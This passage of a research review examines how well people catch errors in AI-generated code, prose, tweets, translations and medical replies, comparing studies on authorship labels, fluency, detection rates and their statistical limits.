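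The students knew when they were using Copilot, so the study can't separate the effect of how the code looked from the effect of knowing who wrote it. It also had no seeded errors, and people who spend less time looking at code don't always miss more errors. The p-values below 0.001 seem to come from treating each token as a separate observation, although the data came from only 15 people. The study is an early warning that people may read AI code less closely, but it doesn't estimate how many more bugs they miss.

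### Layout that helps reviewers

Good layout can also help people who don't read code. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether marketing and sales professionals could find the flaws in an AI's data analyses. The AI wrote and ran code on 27 weeks of sales figures for an imaginary TV company, and the participants saw only a plain-language account of its methods and results. The researchers reviewed the AI's answers for flaws it had made itself, rather than planting any, and also counted valid flaws that participants spotted.

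In the first survey, ten people each reviewed eight analyses. A highlighted note warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best reviewers each earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. The reviewers still found flaws inconsistently and missed some serious ones altogether. They were better at noticing faulty logic than omissions. Most didn't notice that the AI had ignored holidays when it explained peaks in sales, although holidays are a familiar idea in marketing.

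Virk and Liu thought the AI's decisions might be hard to spot inside paragraphs. For a second survey with 18 new participants, they laid out the answers as separate steps with headings. Each person saw four answers in this format and four that also listed two alternative methods for each step. Nine people saw each version of each answer.

The clearest gain came on a task that asked for the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI had tested only $1,000.

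| Version of the answer | Participants who noticed the flaw |
|---|---|
| Paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

The price flaw is easier to see when the answer has a price-testing step that contains only one number. Similarly, an empty "Rollout" heading could expose the gap in the IT proposal.

The samples are too small to prove this. The difference between 8 of 9 and 5 of 10 has a p-value of about 0.14 by Fisher's exact test. The two surveys also used different AI answers, so the flaw may have been more obvious in the second. The comparison within the second survey avoids that problem, but its p-value is about 0.13. Virk and Liu found a substantial gain from layout on only this flaw, and picking the largest of many differences makes a chance result more likely.

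The alternatives had mixed effects. On four of the eight tasks, participants who saw them found the most flaws by a large margin. On three others, including the pricing task, participants did better with the steps alone. In those three tasks, the alternatives were often technical while the flaws were simple, so the lists may have distracted participants from obvious questions, such as why the AI had tried only one price. Where the alternatives helped, most of the flaws participants found had little to do with the listed methods. Virk and Liu think the lists may have prompted people to think harder in general, but they call this early evidence.

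It's also unclear whether any of these changes improved sensitivity. Some participants made invalid criticisms, such as a manager who wanted more data for testing the model than for training it, the reverse of normal practice. Virk and Liu don't compare how often participants made invalid criticisms in each version, so people who saw alternatives may have found more flaws partly because they raised more objections overall.

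Atlassian's polished proposal also had added formatting, but its readers flagged fewer flaws. Its business language may have hidden more flaws than the formatting revealed. Virk and Liu, by contrast, divided their text by the decisions that reviewers needed to check. Headings such as "Vision", "Benefits" and "Next steps" would make the IT proposal look just as tidy but would not prompt readers to ask how staff will hear about the site.

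## Telling reviewers that a person or an AI wrote the draft

Reviewers may decide how closely to check a draft before they read it, based on who they think wrote it. To test this, researchers give everyone the same draft and change only the stated author. Suppose two groups of managers receive the same tidy IT proposal, but one group reads that a colleague wrote it and the other that an AI did. If the groups find different numbers of flaws, the difference must come from what managers expect of people and of AI, because the wording and layout are the same. Al Madi's comparison of Copilot with human partners couldn't separate the effect of these expectations from the effect of wording and layout.

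Polish could change what reviewers expect, because they may guess from a clean page that an AI wrote it. The effect of an authorship label gives a rough idea of how much that guess could matter. Atlassian's "Early Draft" label is different because it indicates how finished the work is, not who did it.

A label could make reviewers more or less careful. Reviewers who think AI invents facts may check every line, while those who think software is reliable may check less. If a sample contains both kinds of reviewer, the average effect could be close to zero even though the label changed how everyone read.

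### Looking time and eye movements

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Each file was a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues check before it is added to the main program. The code came from versions of two open-source projects that predate October 2021, so people had written all of it. The researchers chose seven segments, from two-line fragments to whole functions, and showed each one with an AI label to some participants and without it to others.

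Participants were told to imagine a company that let staff generate code with a chatbot called CodeForgeAI, as long as they labelled it. Participants therefore probably took the unlabelled code for human work.

People looked at the same code for an estimated 39% longer when it had the AI label (95% interval 9% to 75%). The effect was negligible for code that took less than 20 seconds to read, but for one 25-line segment it was about 15 seconds, or 60%. The label didn't change how far people's eyes jumped between stops. Short jumps usually mean line-by-line reading and long ones mean skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but were no more thorough.

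This conclusion relies heavily on one measure. A reviewer who reads a function line by line twice makes the same short jumps as one who reads it once, but has two chances to notice a bug. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who looked longer at buggy code tended to find more bugs. In their own study, Khojah and colleagues planted faults in every file, such as a wrong variable or function call, but didn't count how many the participants found, so nobody can tell whether the extra seconds were useful.

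Besides naming an author, the label highlighted the code, which draws attention whatever the label says, and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. In one file, the description of a function for converting Celsius to Kelvin wrongly mentioned Fahrenheit, and the prompt specified Kelvin. The function's name gave the same clue, but reviewers of the labelled version could also check the description against the prompt. In interviews, 14 of the 32 participants said they had used the prompt, either to test the code against or to understand it. Some of the extra time may therefore reflect the additional information rather than suspicion of AI. The study could have separated these effects by also testing a highlighted label that read "written by a colleague", with the colleague's instructions attached.

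In the same interviews, 20 participants said that the label hadn't changed how they reviewed, and the other 12 said it had changed what they looked for. Of these 12, those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and checked for untidy or inconsistent code, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. The label should therefore make the more trusting reviewers less likely to find substantive errors and the less trusting ones more likely, and an average across both would hide this.

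In an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues (2020), software had written all the code changes, but the researchers presented some of them as human work. As Khojah and colleagues describe it, reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they thought a machine had made the change. This doesn't necessarily mean they scrutinized the change less, since a reviewer who studies the tests may discover that nobody tested the fifth failed login, which is easy to miss when reading only the code.

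### Finding and fixing bugs

The clearest benefit from an authorship label appeared in an experiment that measured repairs. For *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people from a university community, mostly students, to check and repair three small Java programs (a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a zoo management system), with 20 minutes for each. Copilot had written parts of each program, and the researchers had chosen prompts that led it to make mistakes, 12 in all. Fourteen participants knew that Copilot had written the code. The other 14 received no information about its origin, and 11 of them said afterwards that they hadn't realised an AI had written it.

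The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs and the uninformed group 44.6% (p = 0.042). If everyone faced all 12 bugs, that means 97 successful repairs compared with 75. The informed group did better on eight of the bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also worked harder. Their eyes rested on the screen for 254 seconds per task, compared with 207, and they rated their own effort higher.

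The kind of mistake may explain why the information helped. In the path-finding puzzle, Copilot had written the example's answer directly into the program instead of calculating it. The fixed numbers confused one participant, who assumed they had some special meaning. A reviewer who knows that an AI wrote the code has less reason to search for that meaning. Similarly, a game developer in the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues said that strangely complex code probably has a reason behind it if a person wrote it, but just looks strange if an AI did.

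An AI label may therefore help most with mistakes that no competent person would make, because reviewers would otherwise look for an excuse for them. But people often forget things like the adoption plan missing from the IT proposal, so knowing that an AI wrote the proposal gives a manager little reason to suspect that gap.

There are several reasons to be careful with the result. Fixing a bug takes more than noticing it, and the informed group seemed to use Copilot more during the repairs (11.2 times per task compared with 6.1, p = 0.093), so they may have had more help with the fixing. Tang and colleagues also compared many measures between two small groups. If the p-value for the benefit comes from an ordinary t-test on the 28 people, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit runs from less than 1 percentage point to about 26.

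Their explanation for the benefit is also uncertain. They write that informed participants paid more attention to the comments, which contained Copilot's prompts. But the ratio they report, time on code divided by time on comments, was higher in the informed group (0.23 compared with 0.18). That would mean the informed group spent relatively less time on the comments, unless they inverted the ratio by mistake.

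### Accepting and rejecting changes

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about pull requests by people and by AI. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI ones less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If they still had doubts, 43.9% would block approval of AI work, compared with 19.4% for human work.

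If reviewers acted on these answers, an AI label would make them accept faulty work less often. They would also reject correct work more often, because blocking whatever seems doubtful is a change in response bias and doesn't require better judgement.

The experiments on reviewers' decisions show a smaller difference. Huang and colleagues (2020) used eye tracking and brain scans to study 37 students as they reviewed code labelled as written by a man, a woman or a machine. Rahman and colleagues report that the students accepted the machine-labelled code less often, but the difference was small, and the "machine" was an automated repair tool from before LLMs were common.

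*The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 385 participants. Each participant reviewed a code change that included a proposed revision, a small edit that answers a reviewer's comment and others can accept or reject with one click. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Only some of the revisions were correct, so the researchers could measure both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

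The label had no statistically significant effect on the decisions, but complexity did. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. There was also no clear evidence that the label mattered more in complex code, where the eye-tracking participants had spent the most extra time on labelled segments. Reviewers may spend longer on labelled complex code and still make the same decisions.

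The survey and the experiment may both be right. Respondents were thinking of whole pull requests, some of them written by AI agents with little supervision, and 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review of AI work, compared with 14.6% for human work. A one-click revision is small enough for the reviewer to take responsibility for it. Respondents may also have described how they would like to review rather than how they do. Reviewers can also understate the effect of a label, since the eye-tracking participants who said they treated all code alike still tended to give the labelled parts extra attention.

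### Errors in prose

*Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text* (Flores Cruz, 2026), a University of Central Florida dissertation, comes closest to the question of whether a manager would find more mistakes in a written document. Readers looked for inconsistencies in explanatory passages that an AI had written. Some readers saw a human named as the author, others saw an AI named, and others saw no author. The inconsistencies were either internal or external, which in this field usually means that a passage contradicts itself or contradicts what readers already know.

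The stated author made no significant difference to the hit rate, sensitivity or response bias. This is the only one of these experiments to report all three. Reading comprehension and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) predicted how well people detected errors.

A second experiment varied how fast the words appeared. People who read at 100 words per minute had a higher hit rate than those who read at 600, but they were also more inclined to object, and their sensitivity was no better.

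Similarly, the extra time reviewers spent looking at AI-labelled code might have led them to report more bugs that weren't there, as well as more real ones. The comparison is loose because the reading speeds differed sixfold and readers couldn't set their own pace, whereas code reviewers can reread a line that puzzled them.

### Ratings and familiarity with AI

Labels can also affect what reviewers think of the author. Participants in an Atlassian study were less likely to recommend someone for a prominent project if that person had disclosed using AI, even though the work was the same. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested for this penalty among 447 Microsoft software engineers, almost all of whom use AI.

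Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, which had four, two, two and no seeded bugs. The researchers randomly varied the author's title (Level 1, the most junior, or Principal) and whether the description said "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code". This label is cleaner than the one in the eye-tracking experiment because both versions name a source and neither adds information about the code. However, the AI version describes a person who used AI as a tool, not an AI working alone.

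The AI sentence had no detectable effect on any rating. It changed the rating of the author's competence by −0.034 standard deviations (95% interval −0.130 to 0.061). The title did affect ratings, with engineers rating the supposedly senior authors 0.178 standard deviations more competent and their code 0.148 standard deviations more effective. The experiment could therefore detect the influence of a label.

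Neither label changed the number of comments reviewers left. This suggests that the engineers thought less of junior authors without checking their code more closely, but the number of comments is a poor measure of errors found. A reviewer might leave three comments about naming and miss a security bug that another reviewer identifies in a single comment.

The engineers may also have overlooked the sentence about AI, and Butler and colleagues didn't ask whether they had noticed it. At least some had, because 28 of 238 optional feedback responses on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. When asked for the author's level, which was on the screen, the engineers gave the right answer only 48% of the time. Butler and colleagues think that many took this as a question about how skilled the author seemed. If the engineers had instead not read the information about the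 author, the null result for AI would be weaker evidence that the AI label has no effect.

Earlier experiments found a penalty for AI use. According to Butler and colleagues, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in 13 experiments that people trusted others less for disclosing AI use, and Gai, Hou and Tu (2025) found that disclosure also lowered competence ratings at a large Chinese technology company. In the Chinese study, the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI tools. The table lists these results alongside the repair experiment by Tang and colleagues.

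| Participants | Share who had used AI for coding | Outcome | Effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| University participants, mostly students | 29% (Copilot) | Bugs fixed | 13 points more |
| Chinese company, all reviewers | 41% | Rated competence | −0.31 SD |
| Chinese company, non-adopters | 0% | Rated competence | −0.46 SD |
| Chinese company, adopters | 100% | Rated competence | −0.02 SD |
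| Microsoft engineers | 98% | Rated competence | −0.03 SD, not significant |

If non-adopters impose a competence penalty of 0.46 and adopters one of 0.02, a workforce with 2% non-adopters should show a penalty of about 0.03, which is what the Microsoft experiment found. The interval is wide, so the agreement is partly luck. People who adopt AI early may also differ from their colleagues in other ways, so something other than familiarity may remove the penalty. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, and its engineers may be less inclined than most to mark a colleague down for using one.

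Familiarity with AI might also explain why a label helped the students but not the 385 participants in the experiment by Singh and colleagues. Students who have never used Copilot may learn a lot from hearing that it wrote the code, while developers who use AI every day may already check everything for AI mistakes. But the students also had a different task, more time and a different measure of success. No experiment here compared how many errors new and regular AI users find with and without a label.

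The results vary with the outcome measured at least as much as with familiarity with AI. In the eye-tracking experiment, a label increased looking time. Among people unused to AI, it led to more repairs and lower opinions of the author. In the larger experiments on decisions and in the prose experiment, it made no detectable difference. One outcome can change without another. *Critical or Compliant?* found that a confident tone made people miss errors without changing their trust, and the Microsoft engineers' opinions of an author changed while the number of comments they made didn't.

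### What the null results can rule out

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the label has no effect. The competence penalty found at the Chinese company lies well outside Butler and colleagues' confidence interval, so they can rule out one that large. They can't rule out a penalty of 0.1 standard deviations, although one that small would rarely matter in practice.

A label's effect on errors found is harder to measure precisely, because each reviewer either catches an error or doesn't. The table shows the margin of error for the difference between two labels in the share of reviewers who catch the error, assuming each reviewer checks a draft with one error and about half of them catch it.

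| Reviewers per label | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 14 | ±37 points |
| 50 | ±20 points |
| 100 | ±14 points |
| 400 | ±7 points |

If Atlassian's 22% fall is relative and the starting rate was 60%, polish lowered the rate by about 13 points. An authorship experiment with 50 reviewers per label could find no difference and still not rule out a larger effect than that. The same caution applies to the prose experiment, where the margin of error would be about 18 points if 60 readers had seen each stated author and each had judged one inconsistency.

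Singh and colleagues had more participants, but only those who saw an incorrect revision could wrongly accept one. If half of them saw one, there were about 96 per label and the margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points. Even if all 385 had seen one, it would be about 10. Their result makes a very large effect of the label unlikely, but it is compatible with an AI label that prevents one wrong acceptance in every twelve reviews.

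Giving each reviewer more errors to find narrows the margin of error. In the repair experiment, 14 people per group with 12 bugs each gave a margin of about 13 points. Getting the same margin with one bug each would take around 120 people per group. But repeated judgements by the same person add less information than judgements by new people, because someone who misses one bug is more likely to miss the next.

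The Microsoft experiment could give a much more precise answer. Each of its 447 engineers had eight seeded bugs to find, for a total of 3,576 chances, split evenly between the two AI labels. If someone matched the engineers' comments to the bugs, the margin of error for a difference in detection rate would be about 3 percentage points, or somewhat more because bugs in the same piece of code aren't independent. Comments on the piece without seeded bugs would give only a rough false-alarm rate, because an AI wrote that piece and may have added bugs of its own.

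## Machine-written drafts compared with human-written ones

An authorship label changes only what reviewers believe about a draft. When a machine actually wrote the draft, the text differs too, usually in more than its polish. Suppose a manager receives one IT proposal from a colleague and another that an AI tool wrote from a one-line request. The colleague's proposal has typos and no adoption plan. The AI's proposal reads smoothly and includes an adoption plan, but it cites a staff survey that never took place. If managers notice the missing plan more often than the invented survey, the smooth prose may be the reason, but an invented survey may also be hard to spot in any prose.

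The number of errors usually differs too. Suppose the colleague's proposal has six errors and the AI's has two, and a manager finds four of the six and one of the two. The manager has caught a smaller share of the AI's errors (50% compared with 67%), but the AI's proposal is left with one error and the colleague's with two.

A researcher who wants to compare the writing alone can give a person's text to a machine and tell it to keep the content.

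### The same false stories, rewritten by ChatGPT

Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, compared 270 false political news stories written by people with new versions that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) produced in three ways. Ten people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, labelled texts "factual" or "nonfactual" based only on their impression while reading. Each person judged 100 of the human-written stories and 50 of each kind of new version.

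| Text | Instruction to ChatGPT | False stories spotted | p-value for the difference from human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | None | 40.7% | |
| Paraphrase | Paraphrase the story and keep the content the same | 38.4% | 0.24 |
| Persuasive rewrite | Make the story more convincing, in a serious, calm and informative style, and keep the content the same | 24.2% | 0.00009 |
| Expansion | Write a news story from the opening sentences | 21.4% | 0.000001 |

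Paraphrasing, the closest of the three to what a polishing tool does, made almost no difference. Six of the ten people spotted a smaller share of the paraphrases than of the human-written stories, and four spotted a larger share. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, based on their individual scores, runs from about 6 points lower to 2 points higher for the paraphrases. The other two versions had large effects, with nine of the ten people doing worse on the persuasive rewrites and all ten doing worse on the expansions.

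Chen and Shu drew the stories for each version separately, seemingly so that nobody would judge the same story twice. Some of the gaps could therefore arise because the falsehoods in one batch were more obvious than those in another. If the share of people who recognize a story as false varies between stories with a standard deviation of 25 points, the random selection of stories adds a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The falls of 16 and 19 points exceed that margin, but it could easily hide a small effect of paraphrasing, or a small apparent effect could be chance.

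They also tested AI models as readers. In these tests every version covered all 270 stories, so the versions were compared on the same stories. GPT-4 spotted 48.6% of the human-written stories, 41.7% of the paraphrases, 34.8% of the persuasive rewrites and 22.0% of the expansions. The order is the same as for people, with a clearer drop for paraphrases. The pattern did not hold for a collection of false stories about celebrities, where GPT-4 spotted 3.8% of the human-written ones and about 5% of each of ChatGPT's versions.

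The bigger problem is that ChatGPT often changed the content. One original story claimed outright that Barack Obama had decided to spend his retirement planning a coup. In the persuasive rewrite, he "has undertaken strategic efforts which have raised concerns among certain factions". A person could reasonably label that "factual", since some factions surely were concerned. Even the paraphrase, which was supposed to change only the wording, said Obama had "allegedly been rumored" to be involved. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers reported more errors in cautious answers than in assertive ones. Here, though, the added caution may have made false stories harder to reject, because it turned a false claim into a vaguer one that is nearly true.

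Chen and Shu checked whether the versions matched in meaning by having an OpenAI model turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They plotted the results and found that the versions mostly overlapped with the originals. This method can show that two texts are about the same subject, but it probably can't detect a change from "has decided" to "allegedly". Comparing the claims one by one would have caught that change.

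The expansions changed the content most, because ChatGPT saw only the opening sentences and had to invent the rest. People spotted only about half as many expansions as human-written stories, even though more invented details should give readers more chances to notice something wrong. It isn't clear whether this is due to the news style or the kind of detail ChatGPT invented.

Another part of the experiment shows how much the kind of error matters. Chen and Shu asked ChatGPT simply to write a piece of news, and people recognised only 9.6% of the results as false, compared with 40.7% of the human-written stories. One ChatGPT story described a study by a "Garden Research Institute" which found that gardening is good for mental health. The institute, the date and the figures were invented, but most readers already believe the general message. A fluent human hoaxer could have written the same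 story and fooled just as many people. Most of the gap probably comes from what the stories claimed rather than from ChatGPT's prose, because a claim about gardening is easier to believe than a plot to overthrow the government.

Every text in the experiment was false, so there is no false-alarm rate. The serious, calm style may have made people worse at telling true stories from false ones, or just more willing to accept anything written that way. An experiment would also need true texts by people and by machines to distinguish these two effects.

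### True and false tweets

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) compared real tweets with tweets written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The tweets covered 11 subjects that attract false claims, such as vaccine safety and the flat Earth. For each subject, the researchers selected five true and five false tweets from each source, 220 in all. They recruited 697 participants through Facebook adverts. Each participant judged one tweet per subject, saying whether it was accurate or disinformation and whether a person or an AI had written it.

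In the table, a hit is a false tweet that a participant recognised as false, and a false alarm is a true tweet that a participant called disinformation.

| Source of the tweet | Hits | False alarms | d′* | c* | Time on false tweets | Time on true tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 92% | 28% | 1.99 | −0.41 | 23 seconds | 29 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 89% | 16% | 2.22 | −0.12 | 20 seconds | 21 seconds |

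*Calculated from the average scores, so only approximate.

People missed more of GPT-3's false tweets than of the human-written ones (11% compared with 8%), but they were also much less likely to call GPT-3's true tweets false. An experiment that used only false tweets, as Chen and Shu's did, would have missed the second difference. The values of d′ suggest that people told true from false at least as well when GPT-3 was the author, and the change in c means that they objected less readily to its tweets overall. With 55 tweets of each kind, the gain in d′ may be due to the choice of tweets, so it does not establish that GPT-3's prose improves judgement, though there is no sign that the prose made judgement worse.

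Spitale and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's tweets were easier to read and understand. Participants judged them about 22% faster than human-written ones of the same length. This fits the idea that fluent text makes readers more accepting, but clearer text would also help people recognise a true statement as true.

Suspicion of AI can't explain much of the difference, because participants couldn't tell which tweets GPT-3 had written. They thought a person had written 63% of the real tweets and 63% of GPT-3's.

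Exactly half of the tweets from each source were false, but the experiment doesn't separate style from content, because GPT-3 and the human users made different claims. GPT-3 wrote its true tweets in response to prompts such as one asking it to explain why climate change is real, so they probably stated the mainstream view directly. Real users write for followers who know the context, and an accurate tweet may look odd without it. The researchers also labelled a tweet as false if any of its claims was wrong, so a false tweet could include true statements, and the proportion of these may have differed between the two sources. They suggest that future studies compare GPT-3 with public health institutions, whose tweets should be easier to understand than those of random users.

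Participants also recognised about nine in ten of the false tweets, which left little room for style to make a difference. They knew they were taking a quiz about disinformation, a warning that a manager skimming a proposal does not get.

Other comparisons of human-written and machine-written news measure how believable the texts seem. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025), Kreps and colleagues reported that people found AI-written news articles at least as credible as human-written ones. Such ratings don't measure how many falsehoods readers spot.

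GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT models are also far behind current ones. A newer model may be better at keeping the content unchanged when told to, which would make the comparison cleaner, but the grammar edits that Abdulhai and colleagues collected from three AI models in 2026 suggest that this can't be assumed. A newer model may also write false claims more skilfully, which would make them harder to catch.

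### Fewer errors, and a smaller share corrected

Translators have been checking machine-written text for much longer than most office workers have. Correcting a machine translation by hand is called post-editing. In 2016 Google launched a translation system based on a neural network. Its output read much more naturally than that of the earlier statistical system, which pieced translations together from phrases. The change allows a different comparison, between clumsy and fluent machine translations, much as Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after training.

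In 2014 Yamada, a translation researcher in Japan, had students post-edit the old Google system's Japanese translation of a 486-word English passage about Steve Jobs. *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) repeated the exercise with the same passage and output from the new system. The students saw the English next to the Japanese, and their work counted towards a course. Yamada counted the errors in the raw translations, then only the major errors that remained after the students had finished.

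| | Statistical system, 2014 | Neural system, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 43 | 28 |
| Major errors in the raw translation | 31 | 10 |
| Minor errors in the raw translation | 12 | 17 |
| Major errors corrected, on average | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Correction rate | 77.7% | 68% |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the fluent translation, yet their finished texts had fewer than half as many. Both are true because the number of errors left depends on two things:

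errors left = errors at the start × (1 − correction rate)

By this calculation, the students left 31 × 0.223 = 6.9 errors per text in the statistical system's output and 10 × 0.32 = 3.2 in the neural system's. If they had corrected the neural output at the same rate as the statistical output, they would have left 10 × 0.223 = 2.2. The lower correction rate therefore added one error per text, while the smaller number of errors in the neural drafts reduced the total by 4.7. The correction rate for the neural output would have had to fall to 31% for the corrected texts to contain as many errors as the statistical system's.

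A tool that writes better first drafts can therefore compensate for less effective checking by an employer's managers. Suppose managers catch 60% of the errors in colleagues' drafts, and an AI tool makes half as many errors. The final documents would get worse only if managers caught fewer than 20% of the AI's errors. A tool that only tidies the wording doesn't reduce the number of errors in the draft, so it can't compensate in this way. If a draft has ten errors and tidying lowers the detection rate from 60% to 45%, the final version has 5.5 errors instead of 4.

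The calculation counts every major error as equally harmful, but the remaining errors may not be. A Japanese reader can notice an untranslated English word and ask about it, but has no reason to question a natural sentence with the wrong meaning. So halving the number of remaining errors may reduce the harm by less than half.

### Why the correction rate fell

The evidence that fluency caused the fall in the correction rate from 77.7% to 68% is weak. Yamada calls the students' correction rate poorer in the abstract, but says in the conclusion that the two groups' rates didn't differ significantly. The neural translation had only ten major errors, so each one accounts for 10 percentage points, about the size of the whole gap. The study used only one passage, and the groups were students of different years and partly of different universities, though their scores on a standard English test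 were similar.

The two translations also contained different errors. The statistical system often left words untranslated, translated them too literally or got the grammar wrong, and Yamada considers these errors easy to detect and fix. The neural system made few of these errors, and the rest of its errors were mostly mistranslations, in which the Japanese is fine but the meaning is wrong.

This alone could explain the lower rate. Suppose that 10 of the statistical system's 31 errors were as difficult as the neural system's 10, so that students corrected 68% of them, and that they corrected about 82% of the other 21. The overall rate would be (6.8 + 17.3) / 31, or 77.7%, the rate Yamada found in 2014. The students would have checked equally well both times, and the rate would have fallen only because the new system no longer made the easier errors. Running a spellchecker over Shafto's passages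 would lower the readers' overall rate in the same way.

Yamada's results partly support this explanation. Two of the passage's 26 segments were the worst in both experiments, and in 2017 they contained more than half of all the errors that students left. In one, the English was that Gil Amelio, the head of Apple, "turned to" NeXT for new software, and the neural system translated this as him moving to NeXT. The Japanese sounded natural, most students left the mistranslation alone, and they changed less of this segment than average.

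In the other segment, Steve Jobs "was credited" as a producer of the film *Toy Story*, and the translation said that he "became a member". The students changed more here than they usually did, and some wrote instead that he had invested money. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong but didn't know what the English meant. A correction rate counts them as failures along with the students who didn't notice the error. Yamada attributes the difficulty of both segments mainly to the students' English and doesn't consider it specific to post-editing.

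Yamada attributes the lower rate to the neural system making errors like the students' own. Mistranslations were the most common error when students translated a text themselves (42% of the total), and the neural system's errors followed a similar pattern. Someone who thinks that "turned to" means "moved to" will make that mistake in their own translation and accept it in anyone else's. The statistical system's errors were easier to catch because people don't make them. If so, reviewers' ability to catch errors depends on how much the machine's weaknesses overlap with their own, and fluent prose may be incidental.

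Fluency may still have played a part. The students reported about the same effort with both systems, 79% of the effort of translating from scratch for the neural system and 75% for the statistical one, a difference well within chance. But they changed significantly less of the neural text, and even less than students in an earlier study changed in their own first drafts. There may have been less to change, or natural-sounding sentences may discourage editing. Yamada also cites Comparin and Mendes (2017), who found that post-editors of English-to-Italian translations corrected 85% of errors overall but left a relatively high number of errors of meaning. Editors may pay most attention to whether a text reads well, and so miss errors of meaning in a fluent translation.

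A researcher could separate the explanations by putting the neural system's ten mistranslations into an otherwise clumsy translation. If students again corrected 68% of them, the errors themselves would be hard to correct. If they corrected more, the fluent text around the errors would have made them harder to notice in the original translation.

### Fluent sentences with the wrong meaning

Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, estimated how often machines write fluent sentences that have little to do with the original. They tested 36 translation systems, half neural and half statistical, on talks in six languages. They used separate automatic measures to estimate whether each English sentence was fluent and whether it had the same meaning as a human translation. In one example, a Chinese sentence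 about crows teaching their young came out as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed".

Such sentences made up less than 2% of every system's output, or fewer than 40 of the 1,982 test sentences. The true share may be lower, because the fluency measure tended to overrate sentences. Such sentences were consistently more common in neural systems than in statistical ones, even when the two had similar overall quality, and became rarer when the researchers gave the neural systems extra training on similar talks.

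Martindale and colleagues did not have people read the translations, and they leave open how often such sentences mislead anyone. The crow example would probably alert a reader, because it makes no sense in a talk about crows. The sentence about Gil Amelio is more dangerous because it fits the text around it. The automatic test would probably miss it too, since most of its meaning is right. The 2% is therefore a poor guide to how many fluent errors a reviewer has to look for. Yamada counted ten major errors in 26 segments of a fluent translation, though for a different language and system.

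They also suggest that people who judge translations may be subject to a halo effect. In earlier research, people's ratings of a translation's fluency closely tracked their ratings of how much of the meaning it kept. Clumsy wording may have lowered the ratings for meaning even when the meaning was intact. The researchers therefore paired unrelated sentences to get examples that were certainly wrong, instead of relying on human ratings.

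### Unnecessary corrections

A correction rate also ignores changes to passages that were already right. Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019), in *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, had 33 translation students correct English-to-Finnish output from a neural system, a statistical one and one built on hand-written grammar rules, then checked whether each edit was correct and necessary. The students made a particularly large number of unnecessary edits to the rule-based system's output. These resemble false alarms, although an editor may rephrase a correct sentence only to make it sound better.

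The result adds to the evidence that people make more needless changes to some drafts than to others, as they did with paper sketches in the experiment by Yeung and colleagues. But the three translation systems differed in much more than polish, so the students may have been reacting to other features of the rule-based text.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. Koponen and colleagues cite work by de Almeida (2013), in which post-editors failed to make an essential change in 11% to 15% of cases and introduced a new error in 5%. Between 16% and 25% of their changes were matters of preference. A full count of the errors left in a document should therefore include those the reviewer added. If reviewers edit a rough draft more heavily, they will have more chances both to fix errors and to create them. Koponen and colleagues note that people who revise human translations also miss errors and make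 needless changes, so neither problem is unique to machine-written text.

### Clinicians and AI drafts

Hospitals have begun to use AI to draft replies to patients' messages and to write up consultations, and a doctor then reviews the draft. In *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* (Kaur, Budko and colleagues, 2025), 49 health professionals judged ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*. They rated the AI's replies as more readable and more empathetic, but their ratings of accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets.

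A pleasant style didn't raise the ratings for accuracy, which could be good news, but that depends on how accurate the replies were. If the AI's replies contained more mistakes and the professionals rated them equal, style may have hidden the difference. If they contained fewer, the professionals may have been too strict. The researchers planted no errors, so the ratings can't show which of these happened. With only ten replies of each kind, chance could also easily produce a gap such as three AI replies with a mistake and one from the doctors.

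The professionals could also partly tell who had written each reply, correctly identifying 73% of the AI's replies and 50% of the doctors'. Unlike Spitale's participants, who couldn't tell AI tweets from human ones, they may have judged some replies by their opinion of AI.

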